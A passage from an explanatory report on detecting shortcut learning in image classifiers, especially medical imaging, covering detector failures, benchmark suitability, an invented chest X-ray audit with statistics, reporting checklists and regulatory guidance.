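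The last column, which matters more for diagnosis, shows that SpRAy gave usable groups in five of the nine cases and never for sex, the most complex cue. Some of the groups counted as usable were poor. In Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the small groups, but only 6 belonged there. Errors like these can make a correction harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true groups but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

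Automatic clustering almost never worked, so even these results required the researchers to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

A weakness of tests with planted cues is that they count it as a failure when a detector finds a real shortcut that nobody planted. This may explain some of SpRAy's failures. On Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital and happened to appear in only one class. On Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. The networks may really have used these cues, but the researchers could not check because the datasets had no labels for them.

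### Benchmarks that cannot reveal the problem

Shared benchmarks might offer a way around these disagreements, and there is a precedent in domain generalisation, the study of how to make models work on data from new sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) noted that researchers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model, which made their results hard to compare. It introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with revealing that most of the gains reported earlier came from inconsistent evaluation.

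However, the datasets themselves may have been unsuitable because, as noted earlier, a model can use spurious correlations and still do well on many o.o.d. benchmarks (*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025).

A test set can differ clearly from the training data and still reward a shortcut. As a simplified example, suppose a network can label digits by colour, which matches the label in 90% of the training images, or by shape, which gives the right answer 75% of the time on any data. If colour matches the label in 80% of the test images, a network that uses colour still scores higher than one that uses shape. It scores lower only if the match falls below 75%.

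According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the general condition is that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks where it reverses do not show accuracy on the line, the strong positive link between scores on familiar and new data.

Whether a test meets the condition also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used coloured digits from several sources. Colour predicted the label in the same direction in two sources and in the opposite direction in a third. Models did well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding a training source with the usual direction left this gap in place, but adding one with the opposite direction nearly closed it, even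 though the hardest test images stayed the same.

When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmarks, most showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, the audit included datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection based on real-world changes such as new hospitals. The finding offers another explanation for the DomainBed result. Ordinary training uses all the correlations in the training data, so it should perform best if none of them does harm later. Suitable benchmarks are rare, and the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

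Other researchers take accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. This is reasonable within limits, because a benchmark that cannot test for shortcuts may still predict how well a model will do in settings like those it covers.

The subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found with OODSelect weaken the reply, because they show harm that the average had hidden. They also suggest that some of the benchmarks are more useful than the audit implies, since researchers may be able to test for spurious correlations on parts of them.

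If researchers choose only benchmarks without accuracy on the line, they can test whether a model resists spurious correlations but can't estimate how often such correlations do harm. Accuracy on the line can also disappear for reasons other than spurious correlations, such as mislabelled examples, so its absence alone doesn't make a benchmark suitable.

### What can each field test?

A method that works in one field may be impossible in another because the data are different.

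| Field | What makes testing easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | People can name most objects and change the background | Some cues are invisible, and researchers disagree about what counts as shape or texture |
| Language | Researchers can withhold one part of the input or rewrite it | Small edits can change the meaning or the difficulty, and developers rarely disclose all the training data |
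| Medicine | Records of age, sex and hospital let researchers compare groups | Some groups are tiny, and only experts can judge whether an edit is realistic |
| Audio | Researchers can filter out frequencies or replace background noise | Cues such as the microphone or the room may affect the whole recording |
| Network traffic | Every packet has named fields that software can list | Encryption hides the content |

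Medicine has an unusual advantage because hospitals record many of the attributes that matter. But the number of records shrinks quickly when researchers divide patients into groups. In MIMIC-CXR, Cajas and colleagues had to combine all patients who were not white into a single group, which they say probably hides differences among these patients. The Follicles dataset was too small for Delzer and Bender to make the two controlled versions they made of the other datasets. Some medical cues are also hard to find with attribution maps. For example, the wires of a heart monitor in a chest X-ray may reveal that a patient was under observation, but they look different in each image.

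Language researchers can easily write new examples, but they often don't know what data a model was trained on. Finding suitable benchmarks is also a problem for text. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo found spurious correlations to be a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites.

Audio is the hardest of these fields to assess. Cajas and colleagues designed their package to accept representations of any kind of data but have not validated it on sound or text. The closest case in the earlier sections is the static noise that Pahde and colleagues added to electrocardiograms, which, like audio, are signals that change over time.

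The way to look for shortcuts depends on the type of data, as network traffic shows. A computer can list every field in a packet, which nobody can do for the possible features of a photograph. But Wang, Xie and colleagues say that methods for images and text are difficult to transfer to network traffic, because people cannot read the encrypted content to see what a correct decision would depend on. They also criticise earlier traffic classifiers for removing the same suspicious fields from every dataset, since a field can be misleading in one dataset and useful in another.

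### One method or a shared minimum?

Many of these obstacles suggest that a single method is impossible. Cajas and colleagues argue that no one family of detectors can recover every shortcut, because networks encode cues in different ways. Wang, Xie and colleagues want a separate diagnosis for each dataset. A single method may also be unnecessary. A hospital that suspects its network of using the left-right marker can test this by swapping the markers, regardless of how language researchers test for shortcuts in text.

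If teams may choose their own method, they can choose one that their model will pass. Because detectors disagree, a team could report that sex was present or absent in the same CheXpert network's representation, depending on which detector it ran. Most teams could also keep running no test at all, and readers would have no agreed standard to cite in objecting.

DomainBed shows that researchers can share a protocol without agreeing on a theory or a favourite method. Comparing their methods under the same conditions was enough to cast doubt on years of reported progress. Cajas and colleagues call for similar standard benchmarks for shortcut detection, in which at least some of the shortcuts are known.

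Many researchers adopted DomainBed's datasets, but according to the later audit, most of them could not reveal the problem. A required test with the same flaw would be worse than none if people took a pass as proof that a model had no shortcuts. Developers would also learn to pass the test, as they have with other benchmarks.

The arguments for a shared minimum standard are still stronger than those against it, provided the standard covers the evidence a claim needs and leaves the choice of detector open. Teams studying X-rays and teams studying arguments will test different cues, but both can state which features their model should ignore, change one of them, and report what happens to the output. They can also show that their test detects a model known to use that feature, a step most of the audited benchmarks would have failed.

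## What would make diagnosis routine?

A team that wanted to meet a shared minimum for diagnosis could follow six steps, which combine proposals from several groups. No standards body has adopted this sequence.

1. State what the model should use, what it should ignore, and where and for whom it will work.
2. List the cues in the data that predict the label.
3. Measure how well simple baselines do.
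4. Change each suspected cue and see whether the model's output changes.
5. Search for cues that nobody suspected.
6. Report every test, including those that found nothing, and name the cues that remain untested.

The University of Warwick team behind the tumour-grade study call for subgroup tests and comparisons with simple clinical baselines before anyone considers routine use. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, recommend counterfactual testing and repeated expert review. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, want leading journals to require tests on independent data and across subgroups and settings.

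### An invented chest X-ray audit

Suppose a company has trained a network to flag pneumonia, using scans from two hospitals. On held-out scans from the same hospitals, its AUC is 0.90. A third hospital wants to use the network for adults in its emergency department and asks for an audit. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before testing the network, the audit team writes down the intended solution. The network should respond to signs of disease in the lungs and ignore the hospital, the machine, any writing on the image and any medical devices. The team also decides that relying on one of these other cues counts as a fault if changing the cue alters more than 2% of the network's decisions. Setting this limit in advance prevents the team from choosing one that the network happens to pass.

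Next, the team goes through the hospitals' records and several hundred images, and lists 20 cues that it could edit. One is the word "portable", which technicians add to scans from portable machines. Pneumonia appears in 18% of those scans and 6% of the others. The network could therefore use the word to predict pneumonia, but it might not.

The team then trains two baselines. A simple model given only the patient's age and sex, the hospital and the type of machine has an AUC of 0.77. A network trained on scans with the lungs covered reaches 0.80, which preserves three quarters of the original network's advantage over guessing. The original network's AUC of 0.90 is therefore poor evidence that it detects pneumonia, but the baselines don't show that it uses the same cues as they do. They do show the third hospital how little the network may add to what its doctors already know. Kim Branson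 of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the tumour-grade study, said "we've just automated a shortcut" about models that add nothing to the grade.

To test which cues the network relies on, the team edits 1,000 scans once for each cue and compares the network's decisions before and after. As a control, the team also alters a random patch of similar size. A probe measures how well the network encodes each cue. The table shows three of the 20 cues and the control.

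| Edit | Probe's AUC for the cue | Changed to "pneumonia" | Changed to "no pneumonia" | p | Upper limit on share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the word "portable" | 0.99 | 79 | 5 | < 0.0001 | 11% |
| Swap the design of the left-right marker | 0.97 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Add heart-monitor wires | 0.88 | 14 | 4 | 0.03 | 3.3% |
| Alter a random patch | – | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.8% |

If an edit had no systematic effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance. A common threshold is 0.05, but with 20 independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm would be

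1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The upper limits in the last column also include this correction.

The network clearly relies on the word "portable", but it may also use other traces of portable machines, such as the patient's posture.

The network encodes the marker's design but does not rely on it to any degree that matters here. A probe can read the design almost perfectly, yet swapping it changed only seven decisions, the same number as the random patch. With 1,000 scans, the upper limit is 1.8%, which is below the team's limit. The p-value of 1.0 would not be enough on its own, because a very small test would also have found nothing. If the team had edited only 100 scans and seen no changes, the upper limit would still have been almost 6%. The result applies to this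 network's decisions on scans like these. Another classifier built on the same representation could still use the marker.

For the wires, the p-value is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold, so the team can't claim reliance. It can't rule reliance out either, because the upper limit is 3.3%. The team therefore repeats this one test on 4,000 new scans. 48 decisions change, 31 of them to "pneumonia", and the upper limit falls to 1.8%. The network may respond slightly to the wires, but by less than the team decided would matter.

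The team has radiologists label 2,000 scans from the third hospital's emergency department to find out whether relying on the word "portable" does harm. Among patients without pneumonia, the network wrongly detects it in 22% of those with portable scans and 8% of the others. Covering the word lowers the rate for portable scans to 15%, so the word accounts for half of the 14-point gap. The rest could come from other traces of the portable machine in the image, or from lung problems that resemble pneumonia and are more common in patients too ill to move.

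In the fifth step, the team searches half of the third hospital's scans for groups with similar attribution maps or shared errors, and a radiologist examines 12 groups of 40 images. In one group of missed cases, the images have a black strip down one side. Because a search through many groups will turn up some patterns by chance, the team tests the strip on the other half of the scans. Adding the strip changes 41 of 1,000 decisions, 38 of them to "no pneumonia", so the network relies on it.

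The team also tests the search itself by training three copies of the network, one with a planted square, one with a stripe and one with faint noise. A colleague who doesn't know what the cues are searches the copies and finds the square and the stripe but not the noise. This gives the team reason to doubt that the search would find other faint patterns, so it can't say that the strip was the last unsuspected cue.

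The final report gives the results for all 20 listed cues, the strip, and the planted cues. It also includes what wasn't tested, such as the patient's sex, which the team could not edit convincingly. Testing for reliance on sex with a method like ShorT would require the company to train more networks. The report identifies the exact version of the network, because a retrained one might use different cues. If the company responds by blanking out the corners of every image and retraining, the team has to repeat the tests. In a study where a network predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays, the network switched to another cue when one was blocked.

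### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical researchers already have several checklists for reporting studies that use AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), has 27 main items and covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), updates a 2020 checklist for imaging studies and now has 44 items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, by Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to the study protocol *AUDIT-AI*.

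None of the items in the three checklists mentions shortcuts by name. The table compares them with the steps of the audit.

| Step | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM, 2024 update | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Included | Included | Included |
| Sites and equipment | How evaluation data differ from development data | Image acquisition, including the manufacturer | Devices, acquisition, and how outside data differ |
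| Simple baselines | Comparison of models, if relevant | Comparison with published models | Methods for comparing accuracy |
| Changing a suspected cue | No item | No specific item | No item |
| Looking for failures | Results for key subgroups | Best and worst subgroups, analysis of errors | Analysis of errors and bias, if undertaken |

CLAIM's item on robustness comes closest to a test of a suspected cue. It covers "various assumptions or initial conditions", so a study that only retrained its network with different random seeds could satisfy it. Some items would still expose particular shortcuts. For example, TRIPOD+AI includes the treatments patients received and how the researchers handled those treatments, so a study of collapsed lungs should mention chest tubes.

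A study can also comply without running the most informative tests. Under CLAIM, researchers who don't test on outside data need only note and justify the omission. STARD-AI's item on errors and bias includes the qualifier "if undertaken". This wording comes from a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that accompanies a preprint, whose authors left the entry for that item blank.

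TRIPOD+AI leaves out shortcuts partly by design. Collins and colleagues state that it "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". They are unlikely to have left shortcuts out because they were unfamiliar with them. The co-authors include Ben Glocker, who showed why finding information in a model with a probe does not establish that the model relies on it, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on OODSelect.

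Bean and colleagues advise makers of general AI benchmarks to define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and analyse errors. Measuring only the phenomenon would in effect exclude shortcuts. BenchMarker, a tool for benchmark makers, explicitly checks multiple-choice questions for shortcuts, but they are not required to use it.

### How often do published studies comply?

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), which combined earlier reviews that scored studies against the checklist's 2020 version. Across 421 studies, the median study reported 68% of the applicable items. Three items were each missing from at least half of the studies: an analysis of incorrectly classified cases, measures of uncertainty, and the characteristics of patients in each part of the data, which readers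 need to spot a cue such as age.

Compliance was higher in studies published after the checklist appeared than in earlier ones, but did not rise significantly after 2020. The percentages are approximate, and only three of the 28 reviews that used more than one reader measured how consistently readers scored the studies. The data don't cover compliance with the 2024 update, because the researchers finished their search in August of that year.

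A study can score well on a reporting checklist even if it omits an important test. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI systems that look for disease around dental implants, found that studies complied with an average of 73.3% of the CLAIM checklist. None of them had tested its model on outside data, including the one that scored 82.5%. A statement about funding counts as much toward the score as a test at another hospital, so an editor looking for shortcuts should check the individual items.

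Adding more items to reporting checklists could make compliance worse. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. A single item on shortcuts might be enough: "Name the irrelevant features most likely to predict the label, and report what happened to the model's output when you changed them." Authors who had not changed any of these features would have to say so.

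### What do regulators ask for?

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance for companies that want to market medical devices containing AI. It recommends that a device's labelling describe known limitations and performance in important subgroups, generally defined by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment. In the invented audit, an analysis by equipment would have shown the difference in false alarms between portable and other machines, but not that the word on the image caused half of that difference.

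According to MedTech Dive, the draft's examples of bias also include a model over-trained to recognise image features associated with a particular scanner or clinical site, which is a shortcut as this report uses the term.

The draft contains only recommendations, which companies do not have to follow. The FDA has placed the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, below its first priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance topics for fiscal year 2027. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

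Public records of approved AI devices have often lacked the information needed for subgroup analysis. Xtalks, a life sciences news site, cites a review in which only 3.6% of approvals for these devices reported patients' race or ethnicity. The companies may have had unpublished data, but a hospital choosing a device could not see it.

### The cost in labels and expert time

An audit takes expert time, and small developers may not have an expert to spare. The cost varies greatly between steps, though. Editing tests need no diagnoses, because the team compares the network's decision on a scan with its decision on the edited version of the same scan. They don't need many scans either if the network ignores the cue. If no decision changes in *n* scans, the upper limit on the share that would change is about

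−ln(0.05 / m) / n,

where *m* is the number of cues tested. For 20 cues this is 6 / n, so 300 scans with no changes are enough to bring the limit down to 2%. The team can use the same 300 scans for every cue.

Suppose that in the invented audit a radiologist checks 50 edited images for each of the 20 cues, plus the 480 images from the search. At half a minute per image, that takes about 12 hours. Labelling 2,000 scans from the third hospital, at two minutes each, takes about 67 hours. Most of the expert time therefore goes into testing on outside data, which Cabitza and colleagues consider a minimum requirement even for a study that never mentions shortcuts.

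The estimate leaves out the time needed to build convincing edits and to train the copies with planted cues, which could be considerable. Some data also cannot be obtained. If a hospital has seen only 15 patients with a rare condition, the model's error rate on them cannot be measured precisely, however much time experts spend. A team with few resources could stop after the baselines and a handful of edits, as long as it reported that it had not done the remaining steps. Even that may be more work than the risk justifies for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

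### Tests that become targets

Developers who know which edits an auditor will make can train a model to pass the test. This can still serve the test's purpose. If a company trains its network on scans with swapped markers until the swap no longer affects its output, the network has stopped relying on the marker.

A model can learn to handle the test's particular edits rather than the cue in general, as partly happened when McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on examples like those in HANS. Auditors can guard against this by publishing the procedure but making new edits for each audit, with different markers, positions and fonts. They can also keep some edits secret, as Gray Swan does, though this makes outside scrutiny harder.

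A passed audit could also do harm if a hospital took it as proof that a model had no shortcuts and stopped looking. The planted cues give a way to estimate how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that before the search, the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the network has a serious shortcut nobody suspects. Suppose also that the search finds 60% of such shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

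(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

That is a useful reduction, but a hospital should still monitor the network's errors after deploying it. The 60% is uncertain, because real shortcuts may be harder to find than planted ones. Without an audit, hospitals would still take comfort from a high score on an i.i.d. test, which is weaker evidence than an audit.

### When is a correlated cue worth keeping?

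The last objection is that an audit may flag a useful cue as a shortcut. If the cue is correlated with the outcome wherever people will use the model, removing it could make predictions worse for no benefit. Age is one example, because many diseases are more common in older people.

A correlation has to hold at every hospital and also among the patients whose care depends on the model's answer. The chest tube correlation meets only the first condition.

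It also matters whether the doctor already has the information. Suppose a patient's starting odds of a disease are 1 to 20, the signs in the scan multiply them by 4, and the patient's age multiplies them by 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the final odds are 12 to 20, a probability of 37.5%. If the network's output already reflects age and the doctor, not knowing this, multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 36 to 20, a probability of 64%. A company that keeps such a cue should tell users that the network uses it.

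The evidence on removing cues is different for cues that identify a hospital and cues that describe a patient. Removing a hospital cue can help at new sites, as the balanced cohort in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study showed. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (Jang, Yim and Lee, 2026), a review, describes a similar case. xDEEP-MSI, a network that predicts microsatellite instability in bowel cancer, includes a component that discourages it from using traces of the project a slide came from, which made it generalise better.

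Correcting shortcuts based on age, sex and race has had mixed results. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks for chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. Correcting these shortcuts reduced unfairness on data like the training data, but the corrected networks did not necessarily remain the best choice at new sites. Networks that encoded demographic attributes less strongly were often the fairest there.

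Fairness and accuracy at a new site are separate goals and can conflict. In Brown and colleagues' tests, making networks fairer reduced their accuracy when the cue was age, but not always when it was race. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a demographic cue will reduce accuracy, or that it won't.

The most direct way to decide is to compare versions of the model with and without the cue on patients from the hospital where it will be used, including patients for whom the cue suggests the wrong answer. The word "portable" would probably fail this comparison. If the third hospital used portable machines for all its emergency patients, the word would appear on all their scans and raise the scores of sick and healthy patients alike. A cue that passes needs checking again when the hospital buys new machines or starts treating different patients, since either change can break the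 correlation between the cue and the disease.
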